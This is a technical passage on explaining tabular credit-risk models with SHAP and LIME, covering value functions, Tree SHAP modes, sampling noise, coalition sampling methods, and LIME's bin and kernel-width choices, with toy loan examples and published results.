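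The marginal form seems easier to defend for explaining a loan decision to an applicant. The applicant wants to know which parts of the record affected the decision, so a reason that the model never used is wrong. The marginal form still produces impossible records, but if the background contains only people of about the applicant's age, far fewer combined records will have an impossible work history. This background also changes the question, so the lender would have to say that the comparison is with people of a similar age. Hentschel's background lacks this benefit because people with the same predicted risk can differ greatly in age. Hentschel acknowledges that the combined records may be unrealistic.

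### Estimating the conditional value function

The marginal value function needs only a set of rows and the model. The conditional one also requires the user to estimate from data how the features depend on each other.

In the file of five applicants, only one person has 2 missed payments and only one has 6 credit lines, so the conditional value of each single-feature coalition, if calculated from this file, depends on one person. The conditional scores are −1.9 for missed payments and 2.1 for credit lines, compared with −2.9 and 3.1 under the marginal form. A larger file helps with small coalitions, but hardly anyone will share an applicant's exact values for ten or fifteen features.

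Olsen and Christensen describe two ways to avoid this problem. The first is to generate plausible values for the absent features. The software can draw them from training rows that resemble the applicant, from an assumed distribution such as the multivariate normal, or from a model trained to generate them. The second is to train a regression model that predicts the original model's output from the present features alone. Training a separate model for every coalition except the empty and full ones requires 254 models for eight features and 65,534 for sixteen. A single regression model for all coalitions takes less computation per coalition, but it needs a training set that grows quickly with the number of features.

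The conditional scores depend on the estimation method. Olsen and Christensen generated eight correlated features from a normal distribution, so they could calculate the true conditional scores. Methods that assumed a normal or nearly normal distribution had an inherent advantage and were the most accurate for strongly correlated features. When the features followed a different distribution, these methods were noticeably less accurate. TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial tables, gave the best results in most of their experiments. It can make predictions for each coalition without further training. With real data, nobody knows the true conditional scores, so a user can't measure the estimation error this way.

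Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that the two marginal variants gave similar scores, while the conditional scores differed from both. The conditional scores were spread over more features and changed more when the input changed slightly. Estimation error may partly explain this. The researchers trained a network to produce the scores quickly, and its top feature matched that of a long Kernel SHAP run in 80% of cases for the marginal form but only 63% for the conditional form.

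Olsen and Christensen trace the conditional definition to Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017. But Kernel SHAP draws the absent features independently of the present ones. The documentation of shapr, an R package that offers many estimators of conditional Shapley values, presents this as a simplification that assumes independent features. On this reading, Kernel SHAP's scores have an error when features are correlated, and taking more samples can't remove it. The scores don't have this error if the target is the marginal form, which Janzing and colleagues recommend.

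### The two modes of Tree SHAP

Tree SHAP calculates exact scores for decision trees and models that combine many of them, but its two modes use different value functions.

Interventional mode uses the marginal value function and requires background data. Its running time is proportional to the number of background rows, and the SHAP documentation suggests using 100 to 1,000 random rows.

The path-dependent mode needs no background data because it uses counts stored in the trees during training. At a split on a present feature, the algorithm follows the branch for the applicant's own value. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that went that way. The comparison group is therefore always the training data, and the user can't replace it with another group, such as the approved applicants.

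The path-dependent value function differs from both the marginal and the conditional one because it also depends on the order of the splits. For example, we can write the original model, with a risk of 10 for a missed payment, as two different trees. The first splits only on missed payments, and the second splits on letters and then on missed payments in both branches. The two trees make the same prediction for every input. The table shows the scores for a missed payment and a letter, in that order, with the ten people from before as training data.

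| Tree | Marginal | Conditional | Path-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One split, on missed payments | 5 and 0 | 3.5 and 1.5 | 5 and 0 |
| Split on letters, then on missed payments | 5 and 0 | 3.5 and 1.5 | 3.5 and 1.5 |

In the second tree, the algorithm follows the letter branch when only the letter is present. Four of the five training examples there had missed a payment, so the value is 8, as under the conditional form. The first tree has no split on letters, so the value stays at 5. The path-dependent mode lacks what Sarpong and Commey call implementation invariance, the property that models with identical behaviour get identical scores. A single tree trained on these ten people would normally split on missed payments first. But in a random forest, each split can choose from only a random subset of the features, so some trees may well split on letters first.

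By default, SHAP uses the interventional mode only if the code passes background data. Two analysts can therefore explain the same prediction with the same library and get different scores because only one of them passed this optional argument. The default setting, "auto", dates from version 0.47.0, released in March 2025, but *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) reports that supplying a dataset already selected the interventional mode. Gnasso describes the marginal form as the default in recent releases without mentioning that it depends on background data being passed.

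The scale of the output can also limit which value function a user can choose. For a two-class XGBoost model, a common type of tree ensemble, SHAP explains the logarithm of the odds by default. A lender who prefers scores in percentage points of predicted probability has to supply background data and use the marginal value function, because SHAP currently supports probability output only in the interventional mode.

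shapiq, another Python library for Shapley values, also has a TreeExplainer, but it defaults to the path-dependent mode. An analyst who switches from SHAP with background data to shapiq has to request the interventional mode and pass the same background rows to keep the same target.

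## Sampling noise in SHAP

Two runs of SHAP with the same comparison group and value function can give different scores, because most runs only estimate the exact scores. The background rows may be a random sample from a larger group, and the coalitions may be a random sample of all possible coalitions. Enlarging one sample doesn't reduce the error from the other, so a user who wants more stable scores needs to know which sample is causing the variation.

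### Sampling the background rows

A marginal SHAP score is an average, over the background rows, of the scores against each single row. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, likewise write it as an expected value over a random reference row. The usual rules for sample averages therefore apply. If a feature's single-row scores have standard deviation $\sigma_i$ across the $N$ rows of the full group, and a run draws $K$ of those rows without replacement, the standard deviation of its error is

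$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{K}}\,\sqrt{\frac{N-K}{N-1}}$$

The second factor is close to 1 when the run uses a small share of the rows and zero when it uses all of them.

Suppose the lender in the toy model has a very large file in which half the rows are (1, 5) and half are (3, 2). The applicant's missed payments score 5.5 against a (1, 5) row and −4 against a (3, 2) row, so the target is 0.75 and $\sigma_i$ is 4.75. With 100 random rows, the standard deviation of the estimated score is 0.475. The estimate is negative when 42 or fewer of the 100 rows are (1, 5), which happens in about 7% of runs. In those runs, the explanation shows the missed payments lowering the risk, although they raise it slightly relative to the whole file. With 400 rows, the standard deviation halves, and fewer than one run in a thousand has the wrong sign.

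Other parts of this explanation are more stable. The score for credit lines varies around 5.75 with a standard deviation of 0.425, so credit lines rank first in almost every run. The sum of the two scores is even more stable, with a standard deviation of 0.05, because the two kinds of row have nearly the same risk (5 and 6). A user who checks only that the average background prediction is stable would miss the problem with the sign.

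The user can estimate this error with hardly any extra computation by splitting 100 rows into ten blocks of ten and explaining the prediction once with each block. If every run evaluates all coalitions, the average of the ten explanations equals the explanation with all 100 rows. The standard deviation of a feature's ten scores, divided by $\sqrt{10}$, then estimates the error of its average score.

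### Sampling the coalitions

A table with $d$ features has $2^d - 2$ coalitions, excluding the empty and full ones. Kernel SHAP's default budget of $2d + 2{,}048$ covers all of them for up to 11 features, about half for 12 features, and about 3% for 16. A run that evaluates every coalition has no coalition sampling error. Otherwise, the error from random draws is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes about four times as many coalitions.

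With integrated gradients, a user can detect some numerical errors by checking whether the scores add up to the right total. This check is useless for Kernel SHAP because, as Sarpong and Commey explain, the method imposes completeness as a hard constraint, so the total is right even when the individual scores are poor.

Kernel SHAP estimates the scores by regression. It looks for the scores that best reproduce the coalition values by simple addition:

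$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<d}\mu(S)\Big(v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-v(S)\Big)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

subject to completeness. The weight $\mu(S)$ is largest for coalitions with very few features or nearly all of them. If the regression includes every coalition, its solution is exactly the Shapley values. To save computation, Kernel SHAP draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to $\mu(S)$ and fits the same formula to the sample.

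The toy applicant at (2, 6), compared with the single row (3, 2), shows how the sampling error arises. The risk is 6 for the empty coalition, 4 with only the missed payments present, 18 with only the credit lines and 12 with both. Using only the missed-payments coalition would give missed payments a score of −2. Using only the credit-lines coalition would give credit lines 12 and, by completeness, missed payments −6. If the regression contains both coalitions equally often, it returns the correct scores of −4 for missed payments and 10 for credit lines. If 7 of 10 random draws happen to be the missed payments alone, it returns −3.2 and 9.2. Both scores are off by 0.8, but they still add up to 6.

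In practice, the SHAP library would evaluate both coalitions here. With many features, it can't evaluate every coalition, and the same kind of imbalance occurs among thousands of them.

Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, ran Kernel SHAP 250 times on one prediction from a census income dataset and compared the results with the true scores. Nearly all of the error was random variation between runs rather than bias. They also derived a provably unbiased version by replacing one quantity that Kernel SHAP estimates from the sampled coalitions with its exact value. The unbiased version needed more than 20 times as many samples as the original on all four datasets, and more than 1,000 times as many on German Credit. This is probably because the original uses the same sample on both sides of the regression equations, so part of the error cancels. For example, if a model just adds up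 its features, ordinary Kernel SHAP gives the exact scores from any sufficiently varied sample, while the unbiased version still has random error.

### Pairs and permutations

Covert and Lee also proposed paired sampling, in which the software evaluates each coalition it draws along with its complement, the set of all the other features. Without pairing, Kernel SHAP needed 2.5 to 13.7 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy, and about nine times as many on average.

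In the toy model, the credit lines are the complement of the missed payments, so a single pair gives the exact scores. More generally, an interaction between two features shifts the errors of a coalition and its complement by the same amount, and these shifts cancel in the regression. Paired regression is therefore exact for any model without interactions among three or more features, as long as the sample contains enough different pairs to determine all the scores.

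Permutation SHAP benefits from the same cancellation. For the toy applicant, one order of the features gives missed payments −2 and the other gives −6, so an average over $m$ random orders has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{m}$. One double pass, which goes through an order forwards and then backwards, gives exactly −4. If a model has more complicated interactions, double passes still leave some error, which shrinks as the user runs more passes.

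Pairing isn't always worth the extra evaluations. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing benefits Kernel SHAP. For a family of related estimators, *Adalina* (2026) gives the exact condition under which pairing lowers the mean squared error, and that condition doesn't always hold. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if at least two of its three features are present and 0 otherwise. The coalition containing only the first feature has the value 0, which suggests a score of 0 for that feature. Its complement has the value 1, which suggests that the other two scores add up to 1. Completeness already requires all three scores to add up to 1, so both coalitions give the same equation and the second evaluation was wasted.

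### Choosing which coalitions to evaluate

Kernel SHAP's sampling probabilities favour very small and very large coalitions. With sixteen features, it draws coalitions of one feature about 4.3 times as often as coalitions of eight. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, call this choice heuristic. They instead use leverage scores, which measure how much unique information each row contributes to a regression. For Shapley values, the leverage score of a coalition turns out to be

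$$\ell_S=\binom{d}{|S|}^{-1}$$

Sampling in proportion to these scores means choosing each coalition size equally often and then picking a random coalition of that size. The regression reweights the coalitions to correct for the changed probabilities, so it still estimates the same values.

Musco and Witter tested their method, Leverage SHAP, on eight datasets with XGBoost models, for which Tree SHAP can compute the exact scores. The table shows the average error on four of the datasets with ten evaluations per feature. The error is the squared distance from the exact scores divided by the squared length of the exact score vector.

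| Dataset | Kernel SHAP with independent draws | Kernel SHAP in the SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.0300 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| Adult | 0.0596 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
| NHANES | 0.0542 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 0.1180 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

An error of 0.0231 means the estimated scores are typically about 15% of the vector's length away from the exact ones. Across all the paper's experiments, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the library's version. However, the library already uses pairing and avoids repeated coalitions, and the first two columns show that these two techniques together account for most of the improvement. In separate tests of Leverage SHAP, pairing alone reduced the error by a factor of about four or more. Avoiding repeated coalitions typically halved the error for datasets with few features but had little effect for those with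 many. Ten evaluations per feature is much less than the library's default for most datasets, so the table shows how the methods perform with few evaluations.

Musco and Witter prove that a number of evaluations roughly proportional to $d \log d$ is enough for an accurate fit. The accuracy of the individual scores also depends on how closely any sum of scores can match the coalition values. In their experiments, the error of all the regression methods grew as this match got worse.

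Sampling methods may still improve. In *Adalina*'s framework, the best sampling distribution for Shapley values lies between the other two. With sixteen features, it draws coalitions of one feature about twice as often as coalitions of eight. *ShapleyOG* (2026) proposes an adaptive estimator based on Gaussian processes.

Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, try to remove the randomness. They attribute Kernel SHAP's instability to the way it selects coalitions, which they group into layers. Layer 1 contains the coalitions with exactly one feature present or one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200, Kernel SHAP evaluates all 240 coalitions in the first two layers and draws the other 960 at random from the remaining layers. Their method also evaluates all 910 coalitions in layer 3, which leaves only 50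 to draw from layer 4. With a budget of 1,150, it draws no coalitions at random, so repeated runs with the same background return identical scores.

The version that takes the least compute uses only layer 1. A feature's score is then the average of two effects, adding it to the empty coalition and removing it from the full one, plus an equal share of whatever is needed for completeness. These scores don't vary from run to run, but they ignore medium-sized coalitions. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with at least three penalty points, and an applicant has one feature worth two points and three worth one point each. No single feature reaches three points, and removing any one of them still leaves at least three, so both effects are zero for every feature and each gets an equal score of 0.25. The exact Shapley values are 0.5 for the two-point feature and 0.17 for each of the others.

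In tests on real data, the layer 1 scores accounted for 98–99% of the variation in the exact SHAP scores for a house price dataset, but an average of only 2% for a random forest on credit card data. That is little better than giving every feature the same score. Kelodjou and colleagues also report that their regressions fit about as well as Kernel SHAP's, but they measured the fit on the same coalitions they used to estimate the scores, so for layer 1 they didn't test the coalitions that the method leaves out.

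### Deciding when to stop

By default, the SHAP library samples the same number of coalitions for a simple model as for a complicated one. Covert and Lee suggest sampling until the largest standard deviation of any score falls below a fraction $t$ of the difference between the highest and lowest scores, for example $t = 0.01$. To estimate the standard deviation, the software estimates each score several times from smaller samples during the run and scales the variance of these estimates down to the full sample size. It can also forecast how long the run will take. If the largest standard deviation is 3% of the difference after 2,000 coalitions, reaching 1% should take about nine times as many, or 18,000.

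This rule limits the error relative to the range of scores, so it doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. Suppose the scores range from −0.10 to 0.10, and two features have exact scores of 0.050 and 0.051. A standard deviation of 0.002 meets the 1% rule, but if the errors are independent, the two features will be in the wrong order in over a third of runs.

*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes a variance estimator for a sampler that never draws the same coalition twice. The true variance shrinks as the sampler covers more of the coalitions and reaches zero once it has evaluated them all. *Shapley Values* shows that the errors of paired Kernel SHAP approach a normal distribution, which can also be used to construct confidence intervals.

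These error estimates treat the value function as known. In the toy model with 100 random rows, a run can evaluate both coalitions, so its coalition error is zero even when the sampled rows give missed payments the wrong sign. A confidence interval for the coalition error alone can therefore be misleading.

### Rerunning SHAP with new background rows

Hwang and colleagues measured how much the scores vary on four tabular datasets: German Credit, Diabetes (medical measurements), ACS Income (US census records) and Give Me Some Credit, the large credit dataset used for some earlier figures. For each dataset they trained a decision tree, a random forest, an XGBoost model and two neural networks, one of them an FT-Transformer, which adapts the transformer architecture to tables. They then kept each model fixed and explained every test case five times, drawing 100 new background rows each time,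 which gave ten pairs of explanations to compare per case. The table shows the results for Kernel SHAP with the FT-Transformer.

| Dataset | Features | Training rows | Pairs with different leading features | Pairs with different top threes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 790 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 313 | 5.9% | 30% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 36,768 | Not reported | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 36,000 | 42.9% | 49% |

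On three of the datasets, about a quarter of pairs had different top three features. On Give Me Some Credit, the most important feature changed in more than two-fifths of pairs, so the disagreement was not limited to swaps between third and fourth place. The Euclidean distances, however, almost never exceeded the Dirichlet reference.

It's less clear how much of this variation comes from the background rows. On the three datasets with ten features or fewer, the budget of up to 1,024 coalitions covers every coalition, which suggests that the variation there comes from the rows. On German Credit, it covers fewer than 2% of the 65,536 coalitions. Hwang and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP's coalition seed has no effect when the software samples coalitions, so reruns on German Credit may differ in both rows and coalitions. They also didn't verify that they could control the internal randomness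 of Permutation SHAP, which showed a similar pattern of disagreement. For these reasons, they don't attribute all the variation to the background rows.

Their runs with the full training data as background help separate the two sources. The disagreement practically disappeared with all 313 rows of Diabetes, but with all 790 rows of German Credit, the top three still differed in about 9–13% of pairs for the neural networks. The background doesn't vary between those runs, so the remaining disagreement presumably comes from the coalitions. A better coalition sampler such as Leverage SHAP might therefore help on German Credit, but not on Give Me Some Credit, where Kernel SHAP already evaluates every coalition.

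Changing to a conditional value function didn't remove the noise either. On Diabetes, the FT-Transformer's top feature differed in 5.2% of pairs with conditional scores and 7.1% with marginal ones. The estimators also used different numbers of rows and samples, so the value function alone may not explain the gap.

The disagreement was especially large on Arrhythmia, the medical dataset with 278 features. Kernel SHAP kept ten features in each explanation, and two runs typically shared about five of them. The top three features differed in 78–84% of pairs of runs.

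### Larger backgrounds

When Hwang and colleagues increased the number of random rows from 100 to 1,600 on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the share of pairs with different top three features fell from 49% to 19%. Sixteen times as many rows should reduce the typical error to about a quarter, but the disagreement fell by less, probably because many features have such similar scores that even a small error can swap their ranks. On some datasets, the disagreement rose at intermediate numbers of rows before falling again.

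In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment on MIMIC-III, a dataset of intensive care admissions. They trained a small neural network to predict whether a patient would die and explained its predictions for 13,476 admissions. They used SHAP's DeepExplainer, a faster method for neural networks that also needs background data. For each background size from 100 to 1,000 rows, they repeated the analysis with 100 random draws of background data.

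In theory, ten times as many rows should reduce the variance by a factor of ten, and the results were close to this. The total variance across all 21 variables fell by a factor of about 13. The variance for age fell from 153.31 to 11.21 (totals over all the explained admissions). But Yuan and colleagues computed the variance of the absolute scores, so a change from 0.01 to −0.01 would count as no change, and the figures may understate how much small scores vary.

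Yuan and colleagues also examined how the variables ranked over all patients. They divided each ranking into quarters and measured how much two runs agreed on which variables belonged in each quarter. With 100 rows, the average overlap was 0.90 for the top quarter and 0.95 for the bottom, but only 0.79 and 0.83 for the middle two. All four figures were higher with 1,000 rows. The exact order was still less stable. A stricter measure, based on which variables were next to each other in the ranking, rose only from 0.43 to 0.64 on a scale up to 1.

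All patients in a run share the same background, so an unrepresentative draw can shift their scores in the same direction. The noise may therefore not average out, even though these rankings add up the scores of thousands of patients. In both experiments, more rows helped and 100 could be too few. The top variables were relatively stable across a whole hospital, but that finding doesn't carry over to the explanation of one patient's prediction. On Give Me Some Credit, the leading feature for an individual was often unstable. Yuan and colleagues also tested only one dataset and one network.

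A third study, *Influence of Data Characteristics on Machine Learning Classification Performance* (Ihalapathirana, Chandra and colleagues, 2024), reports that larger backgrounds gave more stable SHAP values for patients with type 2 diabetes. This evidence is weaker because the study used the same rows for training and as background, so the model changed along with the background. The example variances also seem to contradict the claim, at 0.0028 with all of the data and 0.0001 with a tenth of it.

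Computing time limits how many rows a user can include. With 100 rows and 1,024 coalitions, one explanation takes about 100,000 model predictions. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 people once. Time grows in proportion to the number of rows, so the same job with 1,600 rows would take about 16 days. Explaining the decision for a single refused applicant with 1,600 rows would take only a few minutes, which is easily manageable for a lender.

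Users who have already run SHAP several times can also average the results. If each run evaluates all coalitions, the average of five runs with 100 rows each is about as accurate as one run with 500.

In an alternative that Covert and Lee describe, the software draws one new random row for each coalition instead of evaluating every coalition with the same 100 rows. The regression then averages over the random choice of both coalitions and rows. They developed this for two methods that explain a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, where it was much faster than averaging over the data for every coalition. The same mathematics applies to a marginal SHAP score, and a long enough run would approach the scores for the full training data rather than those for a particular set of 100 rows.

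### Compressed backgrounds

A user can try to summarize the training data in a small background instead of drawing rows at random. Users commonly do this with K-means, which divides the rows into clusters, and take the centre of each cluster as a background row. Cluster centres made Hwang and colleagues' reruns more consistent but changed the value function.

The resulting scores were often far from those for the full training data. On Give Me Some Credit, the average Euclidean distance from the full-data scores was 0.026–0.051 with cluster centres, depending on the model, compared with 0.006–0.010 with random rows. With cluster centres, the top three features differed from the full-data top three in 78–90% of comparisons. Some of the neural networks' outputs also differed between the sampled and full-data runs, which may explain part of their distance. The decision tree's outputs didn't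 differ, but its results were just as bad.

The toy model shows why this happens. If a single cluster represents the equal mix of (1, 5) and (3, 2), its centre is the average row, so missed payments get a score of 0 in every run instead of 0.75. With 100 random rows, the score varies between runs, but it will usually be closer to 0.75 than the single cluster's score of 0 is. More clusters would reduce the problem.

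Kernel SHAP also weights each centre by the size of its cluster, but in Hwang and colleagues' setup Permutation SHAP gave all centres equal weight, so the two explainers estimated different quantities from the same 100 centres.

*Compress then explain* (CTE) instead selects real rows whose combined distribution closely resembles that of the training data. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced the share of pairs with different leading features from 42.9% to 32.0%, and its scores were, on average, about as far from the full-data scores as those from random rows. On German Credit and Diabetes, the leading feature changed slightly more often with CTE than with random rows. CTE avoids the large shift that K-means causes, but it isn't a substitute for using more rows.

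### Confident predictions

Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (a probability of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations of the uncertain predictions generally varied more, but the rankings for confident predictions also changed substantially. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, several models gave less stable rankings for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

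A possible reason is that a confident prediction can be close to the average prediction. Only 6.7% of the people in this dataset had serious payment problems. If a model predicts a probability of 3% for someone and the average prediction is about 7%, the scores add up to about −4 percentage points. Unless large positive and negative scores cancel, each feature's score is small, and a slight error can change the features' order. Hwang and colleagues also suggest that small, similar scores explain the pattern, although they didn't test whether the imbalance in the data causes it.

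## Bins and kernel width in tabular LIME

What LIME compares an applicant with depends on how it divides each feature into bins and on the kernel width. It has no baseline and doesn't fill in absent features from background rows. The bins and kernel width help define the quantity LIME estimates, so drawing more samples doesn't remove their effect.

### LIME on the toy credit-risk model

To explain the toy applicant's risk of 12 (2 missed payments times 6 credit lines), LIME needs a table of other applicants. Suppose the lender has a large file in which a quarter of people have no missed payments, a quarter have one, a quarter have two, and a quarter have three or more. The last group averages 3.5. The quartile bins for credit lines average 1, 3, 6 and 8, and the applicant is in the third.

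A copy of the library's code, *lime tabular*, shows that LIME draws each bin as often as it occurs in the training data. Quartile bins therefore normally have equal chances, but repeated values can make their chances unequal. For example, if 80% of people had no missed payments, all three quartile edges would be at zero. LIME could then distinguish only "none" from "some", and 80% of its samples would have no missed payments.

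Each feature whose value falls outside the applicant's bin multiplies a sample's weight by $e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$. With two columns, the default kernel width $\nu$ is $0.75\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.06, so this factor is 0.64. The table shows the resulting groups of samples.

| Bins shared with the applicant | Share of samples | Weight of each sample | Share of total weight | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
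| Both | 6.25% | 1 | 11.7% | 12 |
| Missed payments only | 18.75% | 0.64 | 22.5% | 8 |
| Credit lines only | 18.75% | 0.64 | 22.5% | 9 |
| Neither | 56.25% | 0.41 | 43.3% | 6 |

Without the penalty in LIME's ridge regression, which most calculations in this section ignore, the exact scores are 2.34 for missed payments and 3.34 for credit lines. The surrogate predicts a risk of 11.57 for the applicant, slightly below the true 12, because a sum of two separate effects can't fully reproduce a product.

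These scores depend heavily on the other people in the file. If the people with three or more missed payments averaged 5 missed payments instead of 3.5, the applicant's missed payments would score zero. If they averaged 8, the score would be −4.7. The model, the applicant and the bin edges stay the same, but the score changes because LIME compares the applicant's 2 missed payments with the average of the other three bins, which rises from 1.5 to 2 and then to 3.

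### The scores with unlimited samples

LIME draws each feature separately, and a sample's weight is a product with one factor per feature. The features therefore remain independent after weighting, and the formula that Garreau and von Luxburg derive for unlimited samples reduces to a difference between two weighted averages:

$$\beta_j = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[f(X) \mid z_j = 1\big] - \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[f(X) \mid z_j = 0\big]$$

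Here $X$ is a random sample, $z_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is in the applicant's bin and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average with LIME's weights. In the toy example, samples in the applicant's missed-payments bin have an average risk of 9.37 and the others have 7.03, so the score is the difference, 2.34.

The formula contains the applicant's bins but not the applicant's exact values. Two applicants in the same bins on every feature therefore get the same explanation, even if the model gives them very different predictions.

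The opposite problem occurs at the edge of a bin. Suppose a linear model predicts risk from credit utilization, the percentage of available credit that a person uses. The prediction rises by 1 for every percentage point, and utilization is spread evenly between 0 and 100, so the quartile edges are at 25, 50 and 75. Someone at 51% is in the bin from 50 to 75, where utilization averages 62.5. The other three bins average 45.8, so the score is 16.7. Someone at 49% is in the bin below and gets −16.7, although the two predictions differ by only 2.

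An applicant can also change bins even if their own record stays the same, because LIME calculates the edges from the training data. Garreau and von Luxburg's earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), found that with 500 training rows the edges were very close to those of the full population, and that the difference hardly matters for a typical input. But it can matter a lot for someone near an edge. The median of 500 evenly spread utilization values varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so a person at 51% could easily end up on either side of it. With sixteen independent features and quartile bins, about 63% of people are within one percentile of an edge on at least one feature.

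Garreau and von Luxburg also show that the kernel width has no effect if the model is additive, meaning that it sums a separate function of each feature. Each coefficient is then the average of that feature's function in the applicant's bin minus its average over the other bins. The other features cancel out at any width because they contribute the same amount to both averages.

Even for a straight line, the sign of a LIME score doesn't show whether raising the feature raises or lowers the prediction. The −16.7 at 49% means that people in this bin have lower predictions than people in the other bins, not that raising utilization would lower the risk. *Explaining the Explainer* similarly notes that discretization loses the obvious link between the scores and the model's gradient.

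### Choosing the bins

A bin that is too wide can hide the most important part of a model's behaviour. Suppose the lender refuses everyone who uses more than 60% of their available credit, and LIME explains this decision, coded as 1 for refusal and 0 for approval. An applicant at 52% gets a loan and one at 74% doesn't, but both are in the quartile bin from 50% to 75%, so LIME gives both a score of 0.27 towards refusal.

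The table compares three sets of equally filled bins for these two applicants. It is based on the simplifying assumption that LIME draws values evenly inside each bin instead of from a bell curve.

| Bins | Straight-line model, 52% | Straight-line model, 74% | Refusal above 60%, 52% | Refusal above 60%, 74% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four (quartiles) | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Five | 0 | 25 | −0.50 | 0.75 |
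| Ten (deciles) | 5.6 | 27.8 | −0.44 | 0.67 |

Five or ten bins put an edge at exactly 60%, so the two applicants get scores with opposite signs. But with five bins, the applicant at 52% gets a score of zero under the straight-line model, because the average of the middle bin equals the average of the others. Someone who saw that zero might conclude that the model ignores utilization, although utilization is its only feature. Garreau and von Luxburg likewise found that coefficients can drop to zero when the number of bins goes from four to five.

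Finer bins describe the applicant's value for a given feature more precisely. When the model has several features, though, using finer bins without changing the kernel width also makes the other features in the sample less like the applicant's. At the default width for two columns, samples in the applicant's bin for a given feature carry 34% of the total weight with quartiles but only 15% with deciles. With finer bins, fewer samples also fall in the applicant's bin, which increases random variation between runs.

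The LIME library offers quartile, decile and entropy-based bins. Entropy-based bins use the training labels and place edges where they best separate the classes. This can help if the model's predictions change at the same points as the labels. But the labels record past outcomes, not the model's predictions, so if actual repayment problems increase gradually with utilization and the model has a sharp cutoff at 60%, the edges might miss the cutoff.

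A user who knows the cutoff can instead write a custom discretizer and pass it to the library. With two bins that meet at 60%, the applicant at 52% would score −1 and the applicant at 74% would score 1, which matches the rule exactly. This is probably the best option when a lender has documented thresholds, but it is less useful when nobody knows the model's behaviour in advance.

Bins also limit how well the surrogate can fit the model. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, used LIME to explain a random forest trained on a public dataset of wines, and found that the surrogate never accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the model's output. A random forest is complex, but bins can cause a poor fit even when the model is a straight line. In the utilization example, with all samples weighted equally, the surrogate accounts for 56% of the variation if the applicant is in one of the outer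 quartiles and only 6% if the applicant is in one of the middle two. A low value of LIME's measure of fit therefore doesn't show that the model is nonlinear near the applicant.

### Kernel width and interactions

The width starts to matter when the effect of one feature depends on another. Garreau and von Luxburg give a result for models that multiply separate functions of the features. For a model $g_1(x_1)\,g_2(x_2)$ with four equally filled bins, the score of feature 1 is

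$$\beta_1 = \big(\bar g_1^{\,\text{in}} - \bar g_1^{\,\text{out}}\big)\big(q\,\bar g_2^{\,\text{in}} + (1-q)\,\bar g_2^{\,\text{out}}\big), \qquad q = \frac{1/4}{1/4 + (3/4)\,e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}}$$

The bars denote averages inside and outside the applicant's bin, and $q$ is the share of the total weight inside that bin. The first bracket compares the applicant's bin for feature 1 with the other bins, as in an additive model. The second bracket is the average of $g_2$ over the weighted samples, which depends on the kernel width.

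Suppose feature 1 is loan size and feature 2 is income. In the applicant's income bin, $g_2$ averages 1, so a higher $g_1$ raises the predicted risk. In the other income bins, $g_2$ averages −0.5, so a higher $g_1$ lowers it. The second bracket is then $q - 0.5(1-q)$.

The result is sensitive to the kernel width, and sources give different defaults for LIME. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula differs from the documentation's, and Gaudel et al. give a fixed value of 0.75. DIANNA's *lime_tabular*, a wrapper around LIME, defaults to 25. The table shows the factor by which each width multiplies the score for loan size.

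| Kernel width | Source of the width | $q$ | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Example of a narrow kernel | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 0.75 | Default according to Gaudel et al. | 0.448 | 0.172 |
| 1.06 | Default in LIME's documentation, two columns | 0.342 | 0.013 |
| 1.22 | Default according to Garreau and von Luxburg, two columns | 0.318 | −0.024 |
| 1.30 | Default in LIME's documentation, three columns | 0.310 | −0.036 |
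| 25 | Default in DIANNA | 0.250 | −0.125 |

With a narrow kernel, nearly all the weight goes to samples in the applicant's income bin, so the score measures the effect of loan size for people with a similar income. With a very wide kernel, all four income bins count equally, and the score measures the average effect over all incomes. These effects have opposite signs, and both are correct. At the documented default width they almost cancel, and the resulting factor of 0.013 describes neither effect well. The score changes sign at a width of 1.11, less than 5% above the default.

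The row for three columns shows what happens if the lender adds a column that the model never uses. The default width rises from 1.06 to 1.30 and the score for loan size changes sign, even though no prediction has changed. A user can avoid this by setting the width explicitly.

The default kernel becomes less local as the number of columns grows. With sixteen columns, its width is 3, and a sample loses only about 5% of its weight for each feature outside the applicant's bin. The weighted average number of bins a sample shares with the applicant is 4.2 out of sixteen, compared with 4 without weights. The default explanation for a table like German Credit is therefore close to a comparison with people assembled at random from the whole file, although most users would expect a method with "local" in its name to focus on similar applicants.

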